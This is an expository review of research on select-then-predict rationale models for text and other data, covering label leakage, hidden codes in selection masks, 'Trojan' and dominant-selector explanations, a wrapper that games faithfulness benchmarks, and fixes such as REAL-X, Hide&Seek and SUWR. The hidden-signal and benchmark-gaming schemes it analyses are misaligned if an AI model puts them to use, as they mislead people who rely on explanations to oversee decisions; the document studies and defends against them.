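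Unfamiliar input also causes trouble for ordinary classifiers. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by deliberately gaming the benchmark scores. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. They then wrapped a classifier in a program that left its output on original texts unchanged, raised the probability of the predicted label to 1 when the detector identified a rationale, and lowered it to 0 when the detector identified a text without its rationale. In the worked case, a perfect detector would improve sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10 and comprehensiveness from 0.50 to 0.90, while readers would see the same label and highlight as before.

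On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. It raised the score of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. Hsia and colleagues don't claim that anyone has cheated this way. Their result shows that the scores depend on how a model behaves on texts it never receives in use, and that this behaviour can change while its explanations stay the same. One proposed repair is to retrain the classifier on texts with words removed, but this replaces the classifier that needed explaining.

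*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) proposes renaming "sufficiency" to "contextual impact", because the score compares the rationale alone with the rationale plus its surrounding words. A good score may mean only that the surrounding words interfere little, and the rationale itself could still be weak evidence for the label.

The scores are most useful where the structural guarantee fails, as it does for the human rights model. Its best version scored 72.8 on the full set of paragraphs (micro-F1, out of 100), 70.5 on the selected paragraphs and 55.9 on the rest. Sufficiency was 0.040 and comprehensiveness 0.204. These numbers are easier to interpret than most because the predictor was also trained on randomly chosen paragraphs. They still don't show how much the model relied on its rationale. The score of 55.9 on the remaining paragraphs is far above a random classifier's 30.8, either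 because those paragraphs contain evidence of their own or because their encodings retain traces of the removed ones.

### The argument against calling these models interpretable

Zheng and colleagues accept that the prediction results from the rationale, but deny that this makes the rationale an explanation. They support this with a constructed example. An ordinary classifier c′ reads a whole review and labels it positive or negative. A selector s′ then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A new classifier c learns to reproduce the label from this selection, which it can do by counting the words. The resulting model is as accurate as c′ and selects before predicting, but the word it displays for a positive review has nothing to do with why the review is positive.

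The code is easy to disguise. Suppose s′ keeps the three most positive words when c′ classifies the text as positive and the three most negative words when c′ classifies it as negative. The rationales then look sensible, although c′ still determines every output. A single network can learn to imitate c′ and s′ together, so the resulting selector and predictor look ordinary and show no visible trace of c′. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn such a scheme by itself in normal training.

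FRESH also has a full-text classifier behind its selections. Its rule selects tokens by importance and does not deliberately encode a label, but a selector that does can have the same structure. To tell the two apart, a person would have to understand the selector itself. Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about a model if its selector and predictor are both black boxes.

#### Swapping words that should not matter

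To test whether people can understand real selectors, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. The first used the REINFORCE design of Lei and colleagues, and the second used the Kumaraswamy design of Bastings and colleagues. The models classified 43.3% and 47.3% of test sentences correctly, respectively, and selected a little under a quarter of the words.

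The researchers then replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives with words of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". Their program used BERT to generate 30 natural-sounding replacements and chose the best one that was also a synonym in WordNet, a dictionary database. Five graduate students checked 100 of these swaps and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same, and that in all 91 the old rationale would still support the prediction. The main analysis used only swaps that did not change the model's predicted label.

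| | REINFORCE model | Kumaraswamy model |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that changed the rationale | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Swaps that changed exactly one selection | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Selection changes at the swapped word itself | 78.3% | 29.6% |

In the Kumaraswamy model, about 70% of the changes affected a word other than the one the researchers had replaced, often five or more words away. The changes occurred in most sentences, not just a few unstable ones.

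In a final test, graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a model's selections before and after a swap. For each of 20 new sentences, they then picked the real one from two patterns of selection. They gave 45 correct answers out of 80, where guessing would average 40. Guessing alone would do at least this well about one time in six, so there is no good evidence that the students had learned anything about the selector.

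These results are weaker than the argument they accompany. Both models were small, with about seven million parameters and fifteen minutes of laptop training each, and the study used one dataset of short sentences. Most rationale changes involved a single word, which is unsurprising when several words are nearly equally useful. The Kumaraswamy model's rate may also be inflated, because the researchers counted any word with a nonzero mask entry as selected, so a word whose entry moved from 0 to a small fraction counted as a change. The results also don't show how often a harmless rewording changes the prediction through the selector, because the researchers set aside the swaps that changed the label.

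#### A defence of the narrower claim

The best defence of these models is that their careful supporters never promised to explain the selector. Jain and colleagues describe FRESH's rationales as faithful "with respect to" its final classifier. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) accepts that misleading correlations may lead a model to choose implausible rationales, but maintains that these still faithfully reflect the predictor's behaviour. On this view, an unstable selector is not an objection, because even if a synonym makes it choose different words, the new rationale is still exactly the text the predictor received.

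Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the internal encoding that an image classifier computes just before its output, which nobody accepts as an explanation. Unlike the encoding, a rationale is text that a person can read and edit before running the predictor again. If *lovely ruby red* becomes *murky ruby red* and the label stays "positive", something other than the meaning of "lovely" is probably deciding the label. This test would expose the selector that signals the label by picking one word or two, because replacing the words without changing their number would leave the label the same. An ordinary full-text classifier has no such short passage to test.

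The edit test would not expose the disguised version, because the predictor may respond reasonably to positive and negative words and so pass, even though c′ had already chosen the label and picked the words to match. The reply therefore supports the claim about the predictor but not the broader claim that the model is interpretable. The difference matters when someone needs to know whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender, which is the kind of case Jain and colleagues use to motivate faithful explanations. If the word "she" is missing from the rationale, and the program cut the text before encoding it, the predictor did not read that word. But the selector did read it, and may have chosen different evidence because of it.

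## How can a rationale mislead when nobody has attacked the model?

Suppose a selector keeps the first word of a review when the review is positive and the second word when it is negative. From *Pours a lovely ruby red, but the smell is faint*, it keeps "Pours", and the predictor outputs "positive". If another review starts with the same two words but complains about a murky brown beer, the selector keeps "a", and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor only has to learn which label each position stands for to be right whenever the selector classifies the review correctly.

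The usual training objective does not discourage this code. With the illustrative weights from the section on training (0.1 per token and 0.05 per break), the penalty is 0.15 for keeping "Pours" and 0.20 for keeping "a", compared with 0.40 for *lovely ruby red*. The prediction loss can also be lower, because the selector reads the whole review and can pass on a verdict based on all of it.

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained models to select one sentence from each beer or hotel review, and report that standard training often leaves the selector with low-quality rationales. For the palate of a beer, on average only 23.1% of what the standard method selected matched what annotators had marked. Plyler and Chi blame the randomness of training and other parts of the review that happen to correlate with the label. A hidden code is another possible cause,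 and the low match with human choices doesn't show which cause is responsible.

### Label leakage and the capacity of a mask

In label leakage, the selector has already decided the label and signals it through which tokens it selects, not through what they say. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned this idea into an exact condition. Let S be the set of selected positions and x_S the tokens at those positions. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

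p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

The left side is the probability of label y given only the selected tokens. The right side is the probability given both those tokens and the fact that this particular selector picked them. If the two differ, the selection itself adds information about the label.

Their smallest example has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. All four cases are equally likely.

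| First number | Second number | What the selector shows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first number: 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second number: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second number: 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

On its own, a first number of 1 means the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first number only when the sum is 2, so the predictor can infer the sum with certainty. The predictor gets every sum right although the selector shows only three of the eight numbers in the table. It can also infer every number it did not receive, which Oosterhuis and colleagues call feature leakage.

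A text offers far more room for a code than two numbers do. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to keep 10 tokens out of 100, so the choice of mask can carry about 44 bits (log₂ of that number). A two-way label needs one bit, and a choice among four news topics needs two. If the rationale must be a coherent passage of 10 adjacent tokens, it can start in 91 places, which still gives 6.5 bits. Even if the predictor cannot see positions, a selector that may keep 1 to 10 tokens can convey 3.3 bits through the number it keeps. These figures are upper limits, and a model may use none of this capacity.

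### The cheapest solution can be a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined what joint training would produce if it worked perfectly. They use "feature" for any single part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a blood test. Their Lemma 1 states that the best solution selects at most one feature per input if the following conditions hold:

- The input fully determines the label.
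- There are at least as many features as classes (K ≤ D, for K classes and D features).
- The penalty rises with each additional selected feature.
- The program replaces unselected features with a marker that never occurs in real data, so the predictor can recover the mask.

In the proof, a mask selects at most one of D features, so there are D + 1 possible masks, one for each feature and one that selects nothing. The number of classes, K, is no larger than D, so each class can have its own mask. The selector classifies the full input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up which class the mask stands for. This solution makes no errors, so no other solution can predict better, and any solution that selects more features has a higher penalty.

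The lemma does not imply that every one-feature solution is a code, because a single word may determine the label, and the selector can then show that word. If no single word does, a one-word rationale can support perfect prediction only because the choice of word encodes the label. The proof also assumes networks flexible enough to represent any selector and any predictor, and real training may stop well short of the best solution. The lemma does not cover objectives that aim for a target share of the text, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, because their penalty does not always rise with the number of tokens. These objectives still allow a code, since a selector that has to keep 10% of a long text has more masks to choose from than one that keeps a single word.

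Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels, where the mask can serve as an index to a table of probabilities. For a text of 100 tokens, there are 101 masks with at most one selected token, enough for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Allowing up to two tokens gives 5,051 masks. A selector could use the mask to encode a 73% probability that a review is positive without passing on any evidence for that figure.

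#### Digits from one pixel

The clearest demonstration uses L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together. Jethani and colleagues applied it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. When L2X selected one pixel per image, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all the pixels.

Most pixels in these images are either ink or background. If the selector always chose the same pixel, that pixel could separate the images into only two groups, and the predictor could get little more than 20% of the digits right. The rest of the accuracy has to come from which pixel the selector chose. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to guessing, when the same pixels went to EVAL-X, a separate network trained on random selections.

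L2X did something similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. Its accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X, on data where about half the patients had the condition. The digit result is stronger evidence because a few regions of an X-ray could contain real signs of disease.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for leakage on a task where they could calculate the best performance possible without it. Their inputs were ten numbers, each 0 or 1, arranged in five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both numbers were 1. L2X and two other methods, INVASE and TabNet, predicted more accurately than any leak-free selector could with the same number of features. TabNet predicted perfectly with only two features. Without leakage, a predictor would need at least five features to recognise even a label of 0, since it must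 find a zero in every pair.

### How a code can start by accident

A perfect code would be hard to find in a single step, but training can build one gradually. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the text the predictor learns from. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the predictor learns only from those the selector passes on, which may come more often from one class.

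Suppose that early in training the selector happens to pass on only a full stop for 30 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as 60% likely to mean "positive". Its cross-entropy loss on a full stop is then 0.51 for a positive review and 0.92 for a negative one, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. Training therefore pushes the selector to keep full stops in positive reviews and something else in negative ones. If the counts shift to 40 and 10, the predictor's estimate rises to 80%, and the losses become 0.22 and 1.61. The selector and predictor reinforce each other in this way even though full stops have no connection with praise in the original data.

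Liu and colleagues tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless text by removing the prediction objective from the selector, so that it kept a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data for beer aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little sentiment.

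This experiment shows that a predictor can fit its training labels without good evidence. While this happens, the loss puts little pressure on the selector to choose better text. The experiment does not show a selector sending a signal, because the selector wasn't trained to help the predictor. The high accuracy also did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor had probably memorised accidental patterns in its training data. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments held, since it came from a network trained on full reviews, not fragments.

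Liu and colleagues also trained a separate selector to find text in each review that would make the standard model's predictor output the wrong label. It often succeeded, which they take as a sign that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But many beer reviews contain both praise and complaints, so picking out a complaint in a favourable review would also count as a success.

### Leaving out what decides which evidence counts

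A selector can also leave out part of its reasoning while showing relevant evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a protein whose level in the blood indicates heart injury. If the level is abnormal, images of the heart show how serious the condition is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because its level determines which of the other results matter.

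Their Lemma 2 concerns labels that follow a decision tree of this kind, in which each final branch uses a different set of features. If the penalty rises with every selected feature, the best solution omits the features that only determine which branch to take. Here, the selector reads the troponin level and passes the predictor either the heart images or the chest X-ray. The predictor can tell which branch applies from which images it receives, so adding the troponin level to the rationale would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

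Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decided which of two formulas produced the label. That feature mattered for every input, so a complete explanation would always include it. Across three datasets, L2X selected it for 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs, and INVASE for 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%. The lemma predicts 0%. The team attributes INVASE's departure from that prediction to incomplete optimisation, and L2X's to a selection limit high enough to leave room for an extra feature.

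In the medical example, the rationale would contain real findings from the patient's X-ray. A doctor could check those findings and agree with them, but would not learn that the model had set the heart images aside because of a troponin result. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, nothing in the rationale would reveal the mistake.

### Trojan explanations

A Trojan explanation carries information in an unexpected way, and what counts as unexpected depends on the model, the task and the user. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three forms:

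- **The mask as a signal.** The label is in the pattern of selected positions, as in the code that keeps the first or second word.
- **Arbitrary token codes.** The selected tokens stand for labels in a way that has nothing to do with their meaning, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. The number of capital letters or the distance between two dashes could serve equally well.
- **The default class.** The selector passes on evidence for every class except one, and the predictor outputs the remaining class when it receives no evidence for the others.

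The default class is the least strange of these, since a person sorting news might also call a story "business" because it contains no sport, science or foreign affairs. But a highlight cannot mark what is absent, so the user sees a few irrelevant words, or none, and cannot tell why they led to "business". In the digit experiments, a baseline that Jethani and colleagues built to resemble the older methods sometimes signalled a 1 or a 7 by selecting few pixels or none.

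#### Two tests on text models

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals in three text methods: the 2016 design of Lei and colleagues, the Kumaraswamy model of Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH. In one test, they gave a separate classifier only the mask, without any words, and trained it to predict the model's decision. In the other, the classifier received ten or so simple counts from the selected text: how many commas, full stops, dashes, brackets and similar characters it contained, how many capital letters, and how many tokens. These are the results for AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics:

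| Source of the rationales | Correct from the mask alone | Correct from the character counts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.0% (chance) | 41.39% (counts from the full text) |
| Lei and colleagues | 41.4% | 46.83% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 42.4% | 47.69% |
| FRESH | 35.35% | 43.29% |

The masks did better than chance for all three methods. Results on other datasets varied widely. For the 2016 design, the mask alone scored 69.11% on film reviews, where chance is 50%, but only 33.45% on medical abstracts, where chance is 33.33%. Character counts from the rationales did better than counts from the full text in every case Jacovi and Goldberg could test, usually by a few points.

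Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses these signals. They conclude only that nothing guarantees it ignores them. Neither test examines the predictor itself. A more direct experiment would keep the mask fixed, replace the selected words, and check whether the predictor's label changes.

A mask might also reveal the label for harmless reasons. A mask is as long as its text, so the classifier can use length, which may differ between topics. Character counts from the full text, which include length, reach 41.39% without any selector, so 25% is a low baseline for the mask test. The positions of the selected words may also differ. If sports stories name the teams in the headline and business stories give profit figures further down, a selector that simply picks relevant words will mark different places for the two topics. Similarly, a selector that picks out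 the names of companies and countries will raise the share of capital letters in the rationale.

The mask signals are also much too weak to account for the models' performance. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, these three methods had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.92 on AG News, whereas a separate classifier given only the mask reached at most 42.4% accuracy. Either the predictors rely mostly on something else, such as the words, or the classifier missed a more complicated code. Neither test would detect a code based on the choice of ordinary words. The text results therefore establish much less than the one-pixel result, where the position of the selection had to account for most of the accuracy.

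### The dominant selector

A rationale can mislead even when the predictor uses the selected words normally. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies the review as negative and gives the word "disappointed" as its rationale. A reader would assume that the model had missed the context and mistaken mild regret for a complaint.

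In the example, the real cause of the prediction is "Iran", which is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed", a word that also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then gives the predictor "disappointed", which leads it to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

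The predictor can respond confidently to "disappointed", even if the word is weak evidence, because it learns only from the cases where the selector shows it the word. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "disappointed", and 60 of them are negative. The selector, which takes the full review as input, shows the word only in the 50 reviews it classifies as negative, and 45 of those are negative. The predictor therefore learns to give a 90% probability of a negative review when it receives the word, although only 60% of all the reviews containing it are negative. The additional 30 points come from the selector's classification, which may depend on "Iran" or any other text in the review. This meets the exact condition for label leakage above, since p(y | x_S) is 0.6 and p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) is 0.9.

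Editing the rationale would not expose the problem, just as it would not expose the disguised code that Zheng and colleagues describe. To find the problem, the user would have to change "Iran" and rerun the whole model, and nothing in the rationale would lead them to try that.

The selector also needs an incentive to show "disappointed" instead of "Iran". The ordinary objective does not provide one, because both are single words with the same length penalty. In the example, the incentive comes from training the selector to imitate rationales that people have marked. People avoid giving a country's name as grounds for a bad review, so this training discourages the selector from showing "Iran", while the prediction loss still rewards it for using the word. Human-marked rationales can therefore improve gold-rationale F1 while making it harder to see what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg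 also argue that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer makes the error look innocent. Their example is a thought experiment, and they do not measure how often trained models behave this way.

A longer example uses a real Amazon review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but also a little too expensive, rather big for a small desk, and fitted with clamps that tend to fall off. Two hypothetical models both label the review "positive". One gives only the word "nice" as its rationale, while the other selects passages that summarize the review. In the first model, the selector must have weighed the good and bad points, since no predictor could do that from "nice" alone. A user could not learn from that rationale whether the holder's sturdiness had affected the label.

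A selector could also decide on "positive" first and then assemble a balanced-looking summary with slightly more praise than criticism, even though the summary looks safer because it leaves the predictor something to weigh. The length of a rationale limits how much weighing the predictor could have done, but a user cannot tell from a long rationale how much it did.

### Eight claims a reader might make

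Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between what a model does and what people naturally assume when they see highlighted text. They list eight claims that people might attach to a rationale. The table gives each claim in simpler words, alongside what the design provides.

| | Claim about the marked text | What selecting before predicting provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It supports the decision. | It leads this predictor to the label, possibly through a code. |
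| 2 | The model selected it after deciding. | False if the model works as intended. |
| 3 | It is sufficient for making the decision. | It is sufficient for this predictor if the positions count as part of the text. |
| 4 | The model selected it irrespective of the decision. | False if the selector has already settled the label. |
| 5 | The model selected it before deciding. | True of the predictor's output, but the selector may have decided earlier. |
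| 6 | It includes all the information behind the decision. | True of the predictor's input, but not of what the selector read. |
| 7 | The marking pattern alone is sufficient for the predictor. | True of the code that keeps the first or second word. |
| 8 | It explains nothing. | Possible, and the design does not exclude it. |

Readers could reasonably believe any of the first six claims, but hardly anyone would assume the last two. In claims 1 to 3, the rationale is evidence for a decision the model has already made, perhaps from the full text. In claims 3 to 6, it is a summary that the selector produces without aiming at a particular answer, and the predictor then bases its decision on that summary. No rationale could satisfy all six claims, because claims 2 and 5 are contradictory.

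Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict models guarantee none of the six. If the model works as intended, it selects the rationale before making a decision, so the rationale is not evidence for an earlier decision. But nobody controls what the selector computes internally, and it may reach a decision before it selects anything. If it does, the model predicts, selects, and then predicts again, only repeating its first answer, and the rationale is not a neutral summary.

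The argument is convincing for claims 2, 4, 5 and 6. A user who cannot look inside the selector cannot tell whether it decided early, and so cannot rely on any claim about the order of events. The "Iran" and troponin examples refute claim 6, because in both an input that the rationale omits determines the result.

Claim 3 is harder to dismiss. The structural guarantee makes the selected tokens, in their positions, sufficient for the predictor, even when the selector makes a hidden decision. If Jacovi and Goldberg mean to deny this, their claim is too broad.

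The design does not guarantee sufficiency in the senses a reader is likely to have in mind. The word "Pours" is sufficient for a predictor that has learned the code, but a person or an independently trained classifier could not get "positive" from it. Even for that predictor, the word is sufficient only in its original position, since moving it to second place would change the label to "negative". The word may also not be sufficient for the whole model. If someone submitted a review consisting only of "Pours" and nine blanks, the selector would have no ruby colour to base its choice on, and it might select the second position, which would produce "negative". In symbols, p(h⊙x) is fixed, but the selector's output for the shortened text, s(h⊙x), need not equal h.

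The same distinction applies to claim 1. A full stop "supports" a positive label if support means only that the predictor outputs "positive" when given the full stop. But a person who disputes a decision uses "support" to mean that the words count in favour of the decision because of their meaning.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these models could satisfy the summary claims, but the selector would have to be a genuine summariser with no access to the task, so that it could not decide the label in advance. They knew of no such model, and one would be hard to build, because a selector without access to the question may leave out the answer. A general summary of the beer review might keep the faint smell and drop the ruby colour. FRESH does not qualify, even though its parts are trained separately, because its importance scores come from a classifier already trained on the task. Jacovi and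 Goldberg's own proposal, predict-select-verify, gives up the summary claims and selects evidence only after a model has made its decision from the full text.

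## Can training stop the selector from passing hidden signals?

A code between the selector and the predictor works only if the predictor has learned to decode it. Joint training makes this possible because every extract the predictor trains on comes from the same selector. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, the simplest being to train the predictor on other extracts.

### Training the predictor on random extracts

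Jethani and colleagues trained a predictor on extracts that no selector had chosen. For each training example, the program tosses a fair coin for every feature, keeps the features that land heads, and replaces the others with a marker. If r is this random mask and m(x, r) is the masked input, training maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y, averaged over the training examples and the coin tosses. The tosses depend on neither the input nor the label, so the pattern of kept features carries no extra information about the label. At its best, the network outputs p(y | x_S), the true probability of the label given only the values it received. For the word "Pours" in first place, it would learn how often reviews that begin with "Pours" are positive. The code that keeps the first or second word of a review could then no longer signal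 the label.

EVAL-X, the network that got only 11.4% of the digits right from L2X's single pixels, uses this objective to check other methods' selections. A simpler check uses a classifier trained on complete inputs, but it may behave erratically on masked ones. Another simpler check, ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019), avoids this by training a new classifier on the selector's extracts, but that classifier can learn the code too.

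REAL-X is a complete select-then-predict model built on the same idea. Its predictor learns from random masks, as above, while its selector maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ × (number of selected features)]

where s is the selector's own mask. The selector learns from the predictor's errors, but the predictor never learns from the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, a control with the same penalty and gradient method but ordinary joint training, so that any difference between the two would come from the separation.

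On the artificial data in which an eleventh feature decides which formula applies, REAL-X selected that feature for every input in all three datasets. BASE-X selected it for 35.0%, 24.5% and 27.2% of inputs. The digit images gave a similar result:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
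| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

REAL-X still loses seven points when EVAL-X replaces its predictor, although neither network could have learned a code. The selector may have learned to exploit mistakes that its own predictor makes and a second network would not. On the artificial data, 2.6% to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 1.6% for BASE-X.

For each of 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists saw the four methods' selections in random order and ranked them by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These ranks measure the plausibility of the selections, not their faithfulness.

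When the method is applied to text, the predictor may have to label rationales far shorter than any it was trained on. With a fair coin for each word, a 145-word review keeps about 72 words, and a 19-word extract practically never occurs. A coin that lands heads less often would give shorter extracts without revealing the label, but the predictor would still have to handle an enormous number of possible extracts. *Hide&Seek* names this as a main weakness of REAL-X. EVAL-X has the same problem when it receives one pixel out of 784, so its 11.4% is weaker evidence of a code than the fact that no single fixed pixel could separate ten digits.

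### What the selector can still do

Training the predictor on random extracts stops it from learning a code, but the selector still reads the whole input before choosing what to show. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 film reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative. A predictor trained on random extracts therefore gives the word a 60% probability of a negative review, instead of the inflated 90% from joint training, but 60% is still enough for it to predict "negative". The selector can still show "disappointed" only in the 50 reviews it has classified as negative, perhaps because of the word "Iran", and the predicted label will be right in 45 of them.

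Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X does benefit from this kind of choice. In their test with ten binary numbers, REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all did better than any selector could without leakage.

Their smaller example, in which the label is the sum of two numbers that are each 0 or 1, can show how this happens. Suppose the predictor has learned the correct averages from random masks. It outputs 1 if it receives nothing, 1.5 if it receives a single 1, and 0.5 if it receives a single 0. The selector can then do the following:

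| Numbers | Selector shows | Predictor outputs | True sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | one of the 1s | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0, in either order | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | one of the 0s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average error is 0.125, and the selector shows a number in only half of the cases. If it chose those cases at random, the average error would be 0.375. With a penalty between 0.25 and 0.75 per number, the pattern in the table has the lowest possible loss, so training would favour it. The predictor uses no code, but an empty rationale still always means that the sum is 1, because the selector has access to both numbers and leaves the rationale empty only when the predictor's default answer is correct.

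*Hide&Seek* lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues say that it leaks. The two papers use different standards. REAL-X meets *Hide&Seek*'s standard because its predictor cannot learn to read its selector's masks. But the choice of mask still depends on features that the user does not see, which violates the condition set by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

### Replacing the blanks with random values

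*Hide&Seek* introduces a model of the same name that keeps joint training but removes the blanks. The paper explains the danger of blanks with a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate on cool days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm ones. Temperature is a switch feature because all that matters is whether it is above or below 20°C.

A complete explanation would include the temperature every day. But the selector can leave it out on cool days, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "below 20°C". The predictions stay the same and the selector shows one fewer feature on those days, so the total loss falls. The paper's main theorem generalises this argument. Unlike Jethani and colleagues' result on encoding the label with a single feature, it covers any number of classes and numerical labels.

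The trick works on either side of the divide, but a selector can hide the temperature most often by omitting it on the more common side. If 70% of days were cool, it could omit the temperature 70% of the time without losing accuracy. In general, a selector can hide a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most likely range. This is a lower bound on how often leakage can hide the feature. A trained model may hide it less often if training doesn't find the trick, or more often if training finds a different code.

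To remove the recognisable blank, Hide&Seek mixes each feature with a random value:

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ

Here xᵢ is the real value, x̂ᵢ is drawn at random from the feature's values in the dataset, and mᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector chooses. If the selector drops a temperature of 12°C, the predictor might receive 24°C from another day. Nothing marks that value as a replacement, so the prediction will often be wrong, and the selector learns to keep the temperature. Because mᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, ordinary gradients can train both parts. The penalty on selected features starts near zero and grows during training, so the model learns to predict well before it has to cut features.

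The paper tested this on three artificial datasets with a switch feature that is equally likely to fall on either side, so the theorem allows a leaking model to miss it 50% of the time. INVASE identified the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of all relevant features. Correcting only its treatment of the switch raised those figures to at least 99.8%, so leakage accounted for nearly all of its misses.

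Hide&Seek selected 97% to 99% of the relevant features on these datasets, and only 3% to 4% of its selections were irrelevant. It took five seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. It did worse on a dataset that combined closely related features from real credit card accounts with artificial labels that used the customer's age as the switch. There it selected 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant.

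#### Why random values do not exclude a code

Hide&Seek draws each replacement from that feature's own distribution, regardless of the other features. This can produce combinations that never occur in real data, such as a temperature of 2°C on a day with record sales of iced tea. A predictor that had learned which combinations are realistic could recognise the temperature as a replacement and treat it like a blank. This is much harder than learning to recognise one fixed marker, and the experiments showed no sign that it happened. Even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, Hide&Seek identified the switch more than 99% of the time.

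Text would be a harder test, because a pretrained language model has already learned which words tend to go together and might detect the random ones. For example, replacing the dropped words in the beer review with random words might produce *of seven lovely ruby red since hotel was the*. The paper's experiments use tables of numbers, digit images and gene measurements, so they do not show whether random replacement would hide the mask in a sentence.

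The obvious improvement is to draw replacements that fit the features the selector kept. *Hide&Seek* claims that with a yes-or-no mask, this would make leakage impossible, because the predictor would receive inputs with exactly the same distribution as real ones. But the proof treats the set of selected features as fixed, when the selector actually chooses it after reading the input. *Hide&Seek* mentions this problem for another way of generating replacements, but not for this one.

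Realistic replacements alone do not rule out a hidden signal, as an example with two fair coins shows. Suppose the label is the result of the second coin. The selector always replaces the second coin with a new toss, and replaces the first only if the two original results differ. All four combinations remain equally likely, so the altered inputs look exactly like real ones. But the first coin now matches the label 75% of the time, because half of the time it is the original coin, which always matches, and otherwise it is a new toss, which matches half the time. The predictor could learn to use the first coin even though its original result has nothing to do with the label. Training would have no reason to prefer this here, since showing the second coin gives the label with certainty.

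The fractional mask also weakens the structural guarantee. Hide&Seek counts a feature as important if its mᵢ is above 0.5. A feature with an mᵢ of 0.4 would count as unimportant, although 40% of its value still reached the predictor.

### Choosing without reading ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues restrict the selector instead of the predictor. They prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection h depends only on the values of the selected features. In symbols, whenever h⊙x = h⊙x′, the selector must be equally likely to choose h for inputs x and x′.

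In the beer review, changing "faint" to "foul" must not change the probability that the selector keeps *lovely ruby red*. If the selector is deterministic, the mask then stays the same, and so does the label. The structural guarantee would then cover the whole model, not just the predictor after the mask is set.

Their method for meeting this condition is called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. It works as follows:

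1. Every feature starts out hidden.
2. The selector decides whether to stop, using only the features it has already revealed.
3. If it continues, it uses the same information to choose what to reveal next.
4. When it stops or reaches a set limit, the predictor labels the input from everything revealed.

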